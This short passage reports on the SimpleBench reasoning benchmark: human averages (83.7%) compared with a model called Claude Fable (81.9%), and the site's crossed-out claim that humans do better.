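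When SimpleBench began, ordinary people beat every model on its more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable has since scored 81.9%. The claim that people do better is now crossed out on the benchmark's website.
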